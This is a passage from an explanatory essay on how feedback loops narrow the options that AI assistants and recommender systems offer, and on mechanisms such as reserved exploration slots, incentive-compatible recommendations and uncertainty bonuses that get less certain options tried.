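Some useful help also gives the user nothing to accept. Participants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) generally preferred suggestions phrased as questions, because questions left the decision to them. A good question can improve the writer's next paragraph without adding any text itself, so it would not be included in a count of accepted suggestions.

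Developers could reduce this problem by measuring results later, such as whether code still works after a month. But later results are harder to trace to a single suggestion, and they take longer to get. In the constructed example, where the situation comes up 400 times a day, the ten trials would still take less than an hour, but the developer would have to wait a month to learn how they turned out.

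### When tastes change

A user may come to like a style of answer simply by seeing it often. The routing model doesn't account for this, because a road doesn't become faster as drivers get used to it.

Suppose programmers accept the renaming suggestion only 10% of the time at first, but 60% of the time after seeing it 30 times. Ten trials spread over people still unfamiliar with it would yield about one acceptance, and the developer would drop it. The trials would measure current tastes accurately but predict later ones badly. Conversely, a flattering style might be popular for a week and then become annoying.

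A related feedback loop involves users' beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each try to estimate an unknown number. An AI learns from their estimates and gives them a combined one, which they use to update their own. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it earlier, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

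The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's estimate and how much weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. If the number of people multiplied by both weights is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If the product is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1. In larger groups, even smaller weights would have this effect, but people may also give less weight to the views of a large crowd.

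Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each consulted an AI authority that knew the beliefs of the whole group. In one run, opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. The simulated people had instructions on how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about real users. The model also leaves out influences such as fact-checking, which could break the loop.

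This model has a true value that shows when the group has gone wrong, but there is no such reference point for users' tastes. If programmers who see only short completions come to prefer them, their acceptances will support the developer's decision to show nothing else, even though they might have come to prefer large rewrites if they had seen those instead. Which policy is socially optimal may therefore depend on whether one judges policies by the tastes users have now or by the tastes each policy would give them.

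## Do the options that assistants offer become narrower?

Suppose a coding assistant offers both short completions and large rewrites at launch, but a year later offers almost only short completions. This narrowing could have happened in at least three ways.

The developer may never have tried enough rewrites to learn how good they are. This is under-exploration, and more trials would help. Alternatively, the developer may know from millions of reactions that users accept 30% of short completions and 28% of rewrites, but training may turn this small difference into a large one by always reinforcing the option that users accept more often. More trials would only confirm the two percentages. Or a year of short completions may have changed users so that they no longer want anything else, in which case a trial of rewrites would fail now even if an earlier one would have succeeded.

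These cases look the same to someone who sees only the assistant's suggestions. To tell them apart, a study has to vary one thing and hold the others fixed: what the developer has observed, how training uses it, or what users have seen. (A fall in the number of suggestions, like the 21% at Cursor, isn't even clear evidence of narrowing, since the model may have dropped bad suggestions of every kind.)

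### Retraining on what users pick

The image generator Midjourney responds to a prompt with four images, and the user can pick one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB includes these enlarged images, so a new generator trained on it learns from images that an earlier generator made and its users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if this cycle repeats many times.

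In their model, the generator produces K candidates and a user picks one, with better-liked candidates more likely to be picked. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to K. The next generator learns to produce exactly the mix of outputs that users picked, and the cycle repeats.

For example, suppose a generator produces two kinds of output, A and B, equally often, and a user who sees one of each picks A 60% of the time. With two candidates, users see two As in 25% of cases and one of each in 50%. A's share of the picks is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55%, and B's is 45%. In the next round, users see fewer Bs and again slightly prefer A, so B's share falls to about 40%. In general, if B's share is b in one round, it is 0.8b + 0.2b² in the next.

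| Rounds of retraining | B's share with 2 candidates | B's share with 4 candidates | B's share with 2 candidates and 10% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 42% | 46% |
| 5 | 26% | 18% | 32% |
| 10 | 11% | 4% | 25% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 21% |

The users' preferences never change, and they would still pick B 40% of the time if they saw it next to an A. B almost disappears because each round applies the same small preference for A to a mix that earlier rounds have already shifted toward A. This happens faster with four candidates, since a B usually has to compete with several As.

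Ferbach and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when the generator trains only on picked outputs. The average rating (more exactly, the average of e raised to the rating) rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance, until only the highest-rated outputs remain. They also find that, with very many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining produce the same model as one run of RLHF in which the penalty for drifting from the starting model has weight 1/t, so each further round weakens the penalty.

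The model assumes unlimited data, so even an output with a share of 0.2% gets its full share of reactions, and none of this narrowing comes from missing trials. But concentrating on the highest-rated option can lead to under-exploration later. After 20 rounds with four candidates, only about one output in 500 is a B. If users then started to like B more, a real developer with limited data might not notice for a long time.

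How much users lose depends on why they pick B 40% of the time. If every user is nearly indifferent between the two options, losing B hardly matters. If 40% of users strongly prefer B, they no longer get what they want.

### When users disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assume that all users share the same preferences. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each pick follows one of several preferences, chosen at random. They prove that under certain conditions, the generator then keeps producing outputs of each preferred kind.

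A variant of the example shows when this works. Suppose that 60% of users always pick an A if they see one, and the other 40% always pick a B. With two candidates, users still choose A from a mixed pair 60% of the time, so B disappears as before. With four candidates, the chance that a user sees a rare B is about four times B's share, and 40% of users pick it when they see it. B's share therefore grows by a factor of about 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per round while it is rare, and eventually settles at about 32%. So a minority can keep its favourite option from disappearing if users see enough candidates. Falahati and colleagues' main proofs assume a very large number of candidates.

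A test of the idea used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. Formulas based on an image classifier took the place of users. After retraining on a single preference, the generator's images were about as varied as if they came from 1.03 equally common classes (a figure converted from the paper's entropy scores). Two equally frequent preferences raised the figure to 3.0, and five raised it to 5.4. Image quality also improved. But when one of two preferences governed 70% of the picks, the figure was only 1.04, so the 30% minority preserved no noticeable variety.

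Developers also select what users get to choose from. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a generator's owner and the public both selecting from its outputs. It concludes that even well-meant ways of combining preferences can reduce diversity, and that whoever selects first gains power over the outcome.

### When tastes follow the model

In all of these models, users' preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the generator produces, which could be another cause of narrowing. The paper again uses CIFAR-10 and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats instead.

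The drift in users' tastes probably contributed little to this. In each round, their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's current average, so over 20 rounds they could cover at most 18% of the distance. One class still took over when Wei and colleagues varied the speed of the drift, so the initial preference and repeated picking appear to be enough to produce this result.

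Adding original photographs to the training data slowed the narrowing or stopped it. With 90% original data, the classes stayed close to equal. With 50%, four classes that the users didn't favour each made up about 6–8% of the images after 20 rounds, instead of 10%. These results are more useful than the paper's theorem, which guarantees that the starting point won't matter if the share of picked data is small enough, meaning less than about one part in ten billion with the experiment's settings.

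Original data may also fail to help if some users pick in bad faith. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), honest picking again steadily raised the share of the preferred class. When simulated attackers chose some of the images to mislead the generator, adding a limited amount of real data didn't undo the damage.

### More accurate feedback can increase narrowing

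Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *REI* that better information narrowed the range of a language model's proposals. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model narrowed because it lacked information. They trained the model to propose improvements to software, such as a new way to model what a shop's customers want. A second model, the verifier, predicted how useful each proposal would be, and reinforcement learning made highly rated kinds of proposal more common.

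The researchers compared three verifiers, which ranked pairs of proposals correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The share of proposals from the most common family of methods rose with the verifier's accuracy, from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Balancing the training examples across families made little difference.

Some of this concentration may be justified, because a more accurate verifier should favour better methods. But training improved results only for the most common family, while rarer families got worse. The gains on the training task also did not carry over to new tasks. This is good evidence that concentration can occur without a shortage of feedback, although the feedback here came from a verifier, not users.

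The experiment also shows why narrowing is easy to miss. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18–29%. A coding assistant could likewise write many different-looking programs that all solve a problem the same way.

Other work suggests that RLHF does neglect the value of information. Developers often repeat RLHF, using people's judgements of the current model's answers to train the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) calculate the policy update that accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model. It is the usual update plus a term that standard training omits. This term resembles ρ(S − R) in the routing model, which measures how much a trip benefits later drivers.

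For example, suppose people would like a certain kind of answer but the reward model underrates it. Producing that answer lets people correct the score, and the extra term accounts for this benefit. The term also discourages answers that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues found that adding an approximation of this term improved the answers of a small version of Llama. However, they wanted to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and they measured the quality of its answers, not their variety. Their work supports the claim that standard training is myopic, but it doesn't show how much narrowing this causes.

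### When users adopt the system's views

Double-counted evidence can also reduce variety, as in the trust model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In symbols, the condition under which Qiu and colleagues prove that the group ends up with a false belief is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI.

The condition arises because the AI's evidence comes back to it through the group. A piece of evidence reaches the AI with weight λ₁, and the AI passes it on to every person with weight λ₂. When the AI next consults the group, it gets the same evidence back from all N − 1 people, so each trip around the loop multiplies the evidence's weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, this factor is 1.44, and after ten trips the evidence has about 38 times its original weight. New observations arrive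 only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh the errors in the early ones. In the paper's simulations, every run ended on a false value when the factor was 1.1, while runs with a factor of 0.9 approached the truth.

Missing trials can't be the cause here, because everyone in the model keeps making new observations of the true value.

The simulation with 100 artificial people used four opinions from an internet forum, such as the view that population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, every group converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and eight runs gave similar results. Missing trials can't explain this convergence either, because the AI authority received every opinion. But one small language model simulated all the people and the authority, so its biases may have caused the convergence.

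### What real chatbot conversations show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for narrowing in WildChat, which contains a year of conversations from 167,062 people. They removed about 98,000 of the 838,000 conversations because many seemed to come from automated programs. They then extracted the concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

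By the main measure, the diversity of users' messages fell over the year for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot. Users may also have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other.

More specific evidence comes from the three times the website switched to a newer version of the same model. If feedback between users and models reduces diversity, each new version should speed up the decline, because it was trained on more recent human data. The trend in the main measure turned downwards at all three switches, but the trend in another measure, based on topics, turned upwards at one of them, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

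Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences such as language and time. Diversity fell with each new version on all six measures, but only two of the declines were significant. Those two were 0.106 and 0.101 per version, or about a seventh of the residual standard deviation. The decline on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The six measures overlap, and the two significant p-values were about 0.03, so this is suggestive evidence of a small effect.

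Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. WildChat can show whether users' messages became less varied when the model changed, but not whether the new version had too few trials of some answers, concentrated on popular ones, or changed what users believed. A new version also differs from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with user feedback.

### People who write and code with AI

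An assistant can make its users more alike without becoming narrower itself. If a thousand people ask the same model for story ideas, their stories may resemble each other even if nobody retrains it. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the collective diversity of their work. They also cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. These studies cover one half of a feedback loop, the assistant's effect on users, but don't show that users' choices then narrowed the assistant.

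There is also evidence that models lose variety in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research which found that alignment training reduces models' conceptual diversity, and that no model tested was as diverse as a human population. This loss is consistent with both concentration and missing trials, since training on preferences can involve either. The paper also reports that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became suddenly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release, which is consistent with users adopting the system's word choices.

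Coding assistants may suggest a popular library where a lesser-known one would be better. This resembles an app that keeps recommending the main road, but users' feedback needn't be the cause. Language models first learn from public code, where popular libraries appear more often, so a model could favour them before it receives any feedback from users. A developer could test whether feedback adds to this preference by comparing the libraries the model suggests before and after training on users' choices. A more popular library may also be the better choice, because more people maintain it and can answer questions about it.

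### Simulated recommender systems

The best evidence on missing trials comes from recommender systems, which have learned from users' choices for much longer than AI assistants. In an early simulation, Chaney and colleagues trained a recommender on choices that its own recommendations had influenced (*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, 2017). Users' behaviour became more alike, without a matching gain in how much they benefited.

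*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, includes a version of this experiment. In each step, every user sees a list of items and picks one without knowing exactly how much they would benefit from each. The simulations compare a recommender that trains once with one that trains repeatedly on new choices. Chaney and colleagues' benchmark is a recommender that shows each user the items that best match their real preferences. This benchmark is useful because good recommendations can also make people with similar tastes behave more alike.

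The comparison shows that the feedback loop causes extra similarity. But repeated training leaves some items without data and also keeps reinforcing the items at the top, so we can't tell from the simulation how much each effect contributes to the similarity.

### Google's live experiments

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-month experiment in which Google tested exploration on a platform with billions of users. For the test group, the platform reserved one slot for new or little-known content. Once an item had received enough attention, it lost access to this slot and had to compete in the ordinary recommendations.

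An ordinary A/B test would have underestimated the benefit. If the test group's reactions revealed a good video, the main system could also recommend it to the control group. Google therefore divided both the users and the content, so that each group saw only its own share of the content.

In the test group, 4–7.2% more items reached a given threshold of daily views, depending on the threshold. Positive reactions to new content rose by 2.52%, while the total time users spent on the platform fell by 0.12%. This drop gives an idea of the short-term loss from exploration, although time spent is only a rough measure of what users gain.

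*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar three-month experiment on a short-video platform. The researchers counted how many videos became successful after leaving the reserved slots. The number with more than 10,000 positive reactions was 48% higher in the test group, and the number with more than 10 million was 54% higher.

This is strong evidence of under-exploration. The ordinary system recommended these videos widely once it had data on them, but without the reserved slots it would not have had that data for many of them. A 50% increase means the ordinary system found only about two thirds as many successful videos as the one that explored. Learning about existing videos explains only part of the difference. Creators in the test group also produced more successful videos, perhaps because their new work reached more viewers.

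To test whether a larger number of successful videos makes users happier, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the available videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly linearly as more videos were hidden, which suggests that adding videos would help. But the experiment only removed videos, and the benefit of adding more may shrink once users have plenty to choose from.

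Another test used an algorithm that ranks videos partly by how uncertain their predicted ratings are. Over six weeks, positive reactions to new videos rose by about 1–3%, and the number of different topics users reacted to positively rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied users also increased. Users on this platform like new videos, so some of this gain may have been immediate rather than a result of what the algorithm learned.

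### Isolating the effect of missing trials

In an appendix to the same paper, Su and colleagues report their most useful experiment for separating the causes of narrowing. They collected data from two groups of users, one that got the ordinary recommendations and one that got recommendations from a system that explored. They trained a separate model on each group's data, then used each model in the same ordinary system, without further exploration.

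The two models used feedback in the same way and differed only in what they could learn from their data, so any difference between their results came from trials that the ordinary system had not made. The model trained on the exploring system's data was less uncertain and satisfied users better, and its advantage grew over three months. The experiment shows that the missing trials made the ordinary system's recommendations worse, but it did not measure how varied the recommendations were.

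More recent trials provide less direct evidence. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the video app Kwai in Brazil. The new system reserved some recommendations for items with little data and some for items that people were likely to share or watch for a long time. Time spent on the app rose by 0.37%, and the paper's measure for items with little data rose by 2.09%. So a system can explore more and still gain users' attention. But the test changed several things at once, and the other changes may have offset a loss of attention caused by exploring.

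Dividing the content between test groups, as Google did, can affect the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a trial in which every group used the same recommendation system, but some groups had a smaller pool of new posts. Users in those groups viewed new posts for at least ten seconds 16.7% less often and finished 19.0% fewer of them. A smaller pool probably contains fewer posts that suit a given user. Both of Google's groups had a reduced pool, so the comparison between them was fair, but exploration might work better on the whole platform than it did in the test.

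### How much is due to under-exploration?

Google's ordinary video recommendation system missed perhaps a third of the videos that would have become successful, and better data alone improved its recommendations. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for an AI assistant.

The effect could well be smaller in assistants than on video platforms. New videos arrive all the time, and each starts with no reactions, whereas a language model can often judge a suggestion from reactions to similar ones. But a video platform gets its new options from creators. If an assistant stops producing some kind of answer, no outsider uploads it again, although users can ask for it or write it themselves.

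The evidence shows that the options language models offer can narrow even when there is no shortage of trials. Retraining on users' picks can turn a 60–40 preference into near-total dominance by the more popular option, and Zou and colleagues found more narrowing when feedback became more accurate. A measured loss of variety therefore doesn't tell us how much an assistant under-explores. More trials may bring back an option that the assistant rarely offers because it has little data on it. But if the data already show that the option is almost as popular as the usual one, more trials won't help unless the developer also changes how training uses them.

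## What gets less certain options tried?

If more trials of less certain routes would help, some drivers have to take those routes. A navigation app can influence drivers through the information it reveals, the routes it recommends or the prices it charges. Most of the theory about these exploration incentives concerns platforms that can only advise their users.

### A recommendation that people want to follow

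Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed in 2014 that a platform can get users to explore without paying them. Users will follow recommendations that are usually in their interest, even if the platform makes some only to learn something, as long as they can't tell which ones. Economists call such advice incentive-compatible.

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* has an example with two options whose values never change. Option A is worth something between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Option B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Users arrive one at a time and know these odds, so the first user picks A, which is worth 0.5 on average, over B, which is worth 0.4 on average. If the platform then publishes A's value, the next user tries B only if A is worth less than 0.4, so there is a 0.6 probability that nobody ever tries B.

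Now suppose the platform keeps A's value secret and announces a rule, made up for this illustration: it will recommend B to the second user if A is worth less than 0.7, and A otherwise. A second user who is told to take B can infer that A is worth less than 0.7, which makes it worth 0.35 on average. B is worth 0.4 on average, so the user follows the advice. If A is really worth 0.6, this user would have done better on average with A, but trying B helps later users.

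If A is worth more than 0.7, the platform waits for the third user. It recommends B to that user if B has turned out to be worth 1 or nobody has tried it yet. A user who gets this recommendation can expect 0.69 from B and 0.61 from A. From the fourth user on, everyone gets the better option, which is worth 0.70 on average. If the platform had published everything, later users would have got 0.63.

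Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis extended this idea in 2015 to noisy rewards and more than two options. Their platform hides an occasional trial among many ordinary recommendations, and its regret grows at about the same rate as if it could choose for its users.

Most of the difficulty is in collecting the first data. According to *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025), a platform with a moderate amount of data on every option can switch to Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. Under mild conditions, users will want to follow its advice. But the number of users needed to collect the first data can grow exponentially with the number of features each option has. Schiffer and Sellke show that this growth is much slower if the possible options form a smooth ball. A little new information then always shifts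 the best choice slightly, so the platform can steer users towards something new. If the options form a shape with corners, the best choice can stay at the same corner until there is a lot of new information.

### What users must not know

The platform also needs information it can keep secret. In the example of the back road that is either always fast or always slow, the platform has no reports to hide at first. If drivers know their place in the queue, the first one it asks to take the back road knows the trip is a test, expects it to take 33 minutes instead of 30, and refuses.

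This changes if drivers don't know whether they are first. Suppose there are two drivers, each equally likely to be first, and the platform always sends the first driver down the back road. It sends the second there only if the first found it fast, which happens 40% of the time. Out of every seven drivers who get this recommendation, five are first and can expect a 33-minute trip, and two are second and will take only 15 minutes. The average is about 28 minutes, so it's worth following the advice.

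*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) uses this kind of uncertainty to remove a strong assumption. In the earlier theory, all users and the platform start with the same beliefs about the options, and the options' average values never change. In this paper, users can disagree with each other, and the platform doesn't need to know what anyone believes.

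Their result relies on a property called low swap regret. This means that replacing any option with any other, in all the rounds where the algorithm recommended it, would hardly have improved the results. A user who doesn't know which round they are in therefore has almost nothing to gain from ignoring the advice. Users can know roughly where they are in the sequence, to within about 500 places for the 113,495th user, for instance.

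The guarantee is approximate, and it requires users to believe that each option has a real chance of being the best and that values change slowly. It is also weakest for options that the algorithm rarely recommends, because a few bad recommendations barely affect the total regret. A platform testing a doubtful option would normally recommend it rarely.

Information from elsewhere is a bigger problem. Drivers listen to traffic reports on the radio, and diners hear about restaurants from friends. In a variant of the example with options A and B, each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing everything that happened before. If A is worth 0.6, the users who see this history will refuse to try B. The platform doesn't know which users have seen it, so it can't give advice that suits everybody.

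The 2026 paper with this example therefore drops the assumption that users follow any advice that seems reasonable. It assumes only that they avoid an option if another is at least as good in every case they consider possible and better in some. In this example, the platform can still learn enough about B by sending messages designed for people who make up their own minds. But the paper also constructs cases where no message works, and one where exploration succeeds with perfectly careful users but fails with users who settle for an option that is almost the best.

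### Hiding reports from drivers

*Recommending Paths* applies the idea to a road whose condition keeps changing. The platform hides all past reports and tells each driver only which road to take. The paper proves that drivers then follow the socially optimal policy, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1.

The earlier example of the changing back road shows why. After a bad report, the optimal policy there has every fifth driver check the back road. Suppose drivers know this policy but not the reports. About 77% of recommendations to take the back road follow a good report, and those trips take 18 minutes on average. The rest are checks, with an expected trip of 35 minutes. A driver sent down the back road can therefore expect a trip of 22 minutes, compared with 30 on the main road. A driver sent down the main road can work out that the back road would take about 39 minutes. In both cases,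 following the advice is faster on average.

The drivers in this example must not know how long ago the last bad report came in, or they could tell when it was their turn to check. The platform also has to be competent. When *Recommending Paths* replaces the optimal policy with one the platform learns by trial and error, more accurate learning leads drivers to follow the advice under a wider range of conditions.

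Hiding reports from drivers no longer works in Li and Duan's 2025 model, where drivers slow each other down. Without reports, drivers choose roads by their long-run averages. Suppose the uncertain road usually clears quickly, so its average is better, but right now it has an hour-long jam and the safe road is empty. An uninformed driver goes into the jam. A planner would have sent this driver down the safe road, and the jam would have cleared before the next driver arrived. Because the jam could be any length, the price of anarchy is infinite, whatever the discount factor.

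### Revealing some of it

Li and Duan's remedy is selective information disclosure. The platform always recommends the socially optimal road, but it reveals current travel times only if an uninformed driver would choose an uncertain road when the planner prefers the safe one. Drivers therefore learn about a jam, but they don't see travel times that would discourage them from trying an uncertain road when doing so would be useful.

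They prove that the price of anarchy is then at most

1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)/2),

which is never more than 2. With a driver in every slot and ρ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, while myopic routing has a price of anarchy of at least 10. In the worst remaining case, drivers who see the travel times all crowd onto a road that looks slightly faster. If one of them took the other road, this would at best halve the travel time for everyone who came later.

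The failure of plain hiding and the bound of 2 seem to rest on different assumptions about whether drivers follow advice. Plain hiding fails only if the uninformed driver ignores the recommendation to take the safe road. But in the case where myopic routing did so badly, the two roads look equally slow, the platform hides the travel times, and the safe road has the better long-run average, so a driver tries the other road only if they follow the recommendation to take it. The bound of 2 therefore depends on how much drivers infer from advice, and drivers who infer that much might also have avoided the jam under plain hiding.

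Many drivers can also check a second app. Li and Duan calculate what happens if only a share φ of drivers rely on a single one. The price of anarchy is then at most the larger of the bound above and

1/(1 − (1 − φ)ρ^(1/λ)).

The guarantee stays the same as long as at least half of drivers use one app. If only one in five uses it, the bound at ρ = 0.99 rises from about 2 to 4.8.

### Random recommendations

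In the 2024 model, where many drivers arrive together, Li and Duan find that hiding information fails again, and so does giving each driver a fixed recommendation. A driver who is told to take an uncertain road learns only that the platform is sending at least one person there, which is almost no information in a large crowd.

The platform combines hiding information with random recommendations. It randomly divides arriving drivers into two groups. One group gets no information and chooses by long-run averages. Each driver in the other group gets a random recommendation, which is more likely to be the uncertain road if that road currently looks good. For example, suppose the road looks good half of the time, and the platform recommends it to 60% of the group when it looks good and 20% when it looks bad. A driver who gets this recommendation can infer a 75% chance that the road looks good.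 Yet 20% of the group explores the road when it looks bad.

Li and Duan's condition for drivers to follow such advice compares only these probabilities, which isn't always enough. A driver who would save 5 minutes on a good road and lose 30 on a bad one should refuse if the chance of a good road is 75%. The platform would have to cut the 20% to 10% or less, so it would learn more slowly about roads with a large downside.

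With this mechanism, the price of anarchy is below 1.25, and Li and Duan prove that no other information rule can do better. The remaining loss occurs when the uncertain roads are so good that everyone takes them whatever information the platform gives them. The bound falls with more uncertain roads. For a very large crowd, it is 1.25 with one and 1.1 with four.

Daily commuters are harder to steer because they remember what they saw yesterday. Li and Duan's mechanism for them lets those who found an uncertain road clear yesterday choose for themselves. The others get random recommendations, with a substantial chance of being sent to that road if it is clear and a tiny chance if it isn't. That tiny chance means some commuters still check a bad road, which selfish commuters stop doing after a bad report.

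For N uncertain roads, the price of anarchy is then 1 + 1/(4N + 3), again the best that any information rule can achieve. (The paper's abstract gives the fraction's numerator as 9, but its theorem and conclusion give 1.) A short calculation for one uncertain road confirms the smaller figure. Suppose this road is clear and has no cost apart from congestion, while the predictable road has a fixed cost of 1. On both roads, congestion adds a cost equal to the share of commuters there. If everyone takes the uncertain road, everyone's cost is 1, and nobody would gain by switching. A planner would send a quarter of them down the predictable road, where each has a cost of 1.25, and the cost for the rest would fall to 0.75. The average is 0.875, so the ratio is 8/7. No message can produce this split, because the commuters drove on the uncertain road yesterday and know that it's clear.

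Li and Duan also tested the three mechanisms in simulations based on Baidu traffic data. The table gives the additional cost compared with the socially optimal policy.

| Simulation | Mechanism | Worst-case ratio | Extra cost with the mechanism | Extra cost if the app shares everything | Extra cost if it hides everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, one driver at a time | Selective disclosure | at most 2 | up to 20% | over 100% | over 180% |
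| Beijing, many drivers at once | Hiding plus random recommendations | below 1.25 | under 5% | about 90% | about 125% |
| Shanghai, daily commuters | Recommendations based on what people saw | at most 1.14 | under 5% | about 20% | about 40% |

In all three simulations, hiding everything was worse than sharing everything. If these models are right, a platform that stopped publishing reports would make things worse. But the simulated drivers respond to advice as the theory assumes, and none of the papers tests whether real drivers would.

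### Paying people to explore, or to stay away

Sometimes no information rule helps. In the restaurant example from Li and colleagues' queueing model, the worst news the platform can give is that the queue was just full, and a customer who knows this still expects as much from the restaurant as from the reliable service. Any other report, or none, makes the restaurant look at least as good, so customers keep going there too often.

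The platform can use money to change customers' choices. Li and colleagues divide customers into cycles. In each cycle, the platform charges some customers, then uses the money to reward others for making the socially optimal choice, without ever going into debt. They prove that this keeps the price of anarchy below 2.

The same method can also encourage exploration. Suppose the reliable service is worth 10 and, after a report of a long queue, the restaurant is worth 4, 6 and 8 to the next three customers. The planner wants the third to go to the restaurant and report back, so the platform has to pay that customer 2. Under the paper's rule, it charges the first two customers 6 and 4, the most it can charge without sending them to the restaurant. It takes in 10 and pays out 2, although charging each of them 1 would have been enough to cover the payment.

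In a simulation based on food-delivery data from Dubai, the planner's total benefit was more than 4.4 times the myopic total with one restaurant, but less than twice the total under the payment scheme. How often customers arrive and how long orders take come from the data, but the benefits and penalties are invented. The reliable option in this simulation is cooking at home, so the platform would have to charge people when they cook, and few would stay signed up if it did.

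A platform can use access to data instead of money to get people to try other options. *Dynamic routing for social information sharing* (2016) models travellers who collect useful information on their way and would all take the cheaper of two paths if left alone. It compares side payments with denying travellers on the cheaper path access to what others have collected. Denying access costs the platform nothing directly, but some people may leave. Differences between users can make one mechanism more efficient and the other less so, and the paper proposes combining the two.

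How much would a platform have to pay in general? Frazier, Kempe and colleagues answered this in *Incentivizing Exploration* (2014) for bandit problems with selfish users. Let b be the platform's total payments and a the total value lost, each as a share of the most that a planner could achieve, with all amounts discounted. They prove that the platform can guarantee a given pair of a and b in every such problem if

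√a + √b > √ρ,

and that it can't if the left side is smaller. At ρ = 0.9, a platform that pays nothing may lose 90% of the value in the worst case. To be sure of losing almost nothing, it may have to pay out 90%. But paying slightly more than 22.5% is enough to limit the loss to 22.5%, so moderate payments prevent most of the damage.

This is again a worst case. In the back-road example, compensating the first driver would cost far less than later drivers gain.

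### What carries over to assistants

Cursor doesn't have to persuade programmers to look at a suggestion, so it has little use for these recommendation rules. Persuasion matters when a chatbot's developer wants to learn how advice turns out. If the chatbot recommends a little-known software library, the developer can see right away whether the programmer likes the idea, but can learn whether the library works well only if the programmer uses it. The programmer can also look the library up, much as the driver can listen to the radio. The theory of incentive-compatible recommendations applies almost unchanged to this kind of advice.

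Payments are simpler for a developer because it usually benefits from the exploration. It can pay people to evaluate unusual answers, or give a discount to users who agree to see more of them. But people who volunteer to see unusual answers probably differ from those who don't, so their reactions may not be typical.

In most cases, the developer only has to decide which options to show and how often. Random sampling already brings up some less certain options, but each appears less often as training makes the model less likely to choose it. A developer can stop this decline by reserving a fixed share of requests for options the model would otherwise withhold, as Google did with its slots for new videos.

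In the constructed example of the renaming suggestion, the situation comes up 400 times a day. If the developer shows the suggestion in a random 1% of these cases, ten trials take two and a half days. Showing it every time would produce ten trials in less than an hour, but the slower test spreads them over more users and leaves time to stop if something goes wrong. Because the developer knows the share, each reaction can also stand for 100 cases, which gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of how often users would accept the suggestion if it always appeared.

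A reserved share never stops by itself, however. It goes on testing a suggestion that users have already rejected thousands of times.

### Uncertainty bonuses

Developers can avoid this waste by adding an uncertainty bonus, as the *Congested Bandits* algorithm does for routes with few observations. Suppose programmers have accepted each of two suggestions 20% of the time, but one has appeared 10,000 times and the other only five. Under Cursor's simplified reward, neither passes the 25% threshold. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's likely error, is 0.4 percentage points for the first suggestion and 18 for the second. If the developer adds one standard error to each estimate, the first rises to 20.4% and stays hidden, while the second rises to 38% and is shown. If programmers keep accepting the second suggestion 20% of the time, it will be hidden again once it has appeared about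 64 times.

A bonus based on how often each answer has been tried is harder to use with a language model, which rarely writes exactly the same answer twice. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The bonus then favours answers that some of the reward models rate highly and others don't.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues use this to choose pairs of answers. Their method picks one plausible reward model at random and takes the answer it rates highest, then does the same with another. The two answers differ most when the plausible reward models rate answers differently, which is also when a person's choice between them is most informative. In their experiments, the method needed far fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach the same quality of answers.

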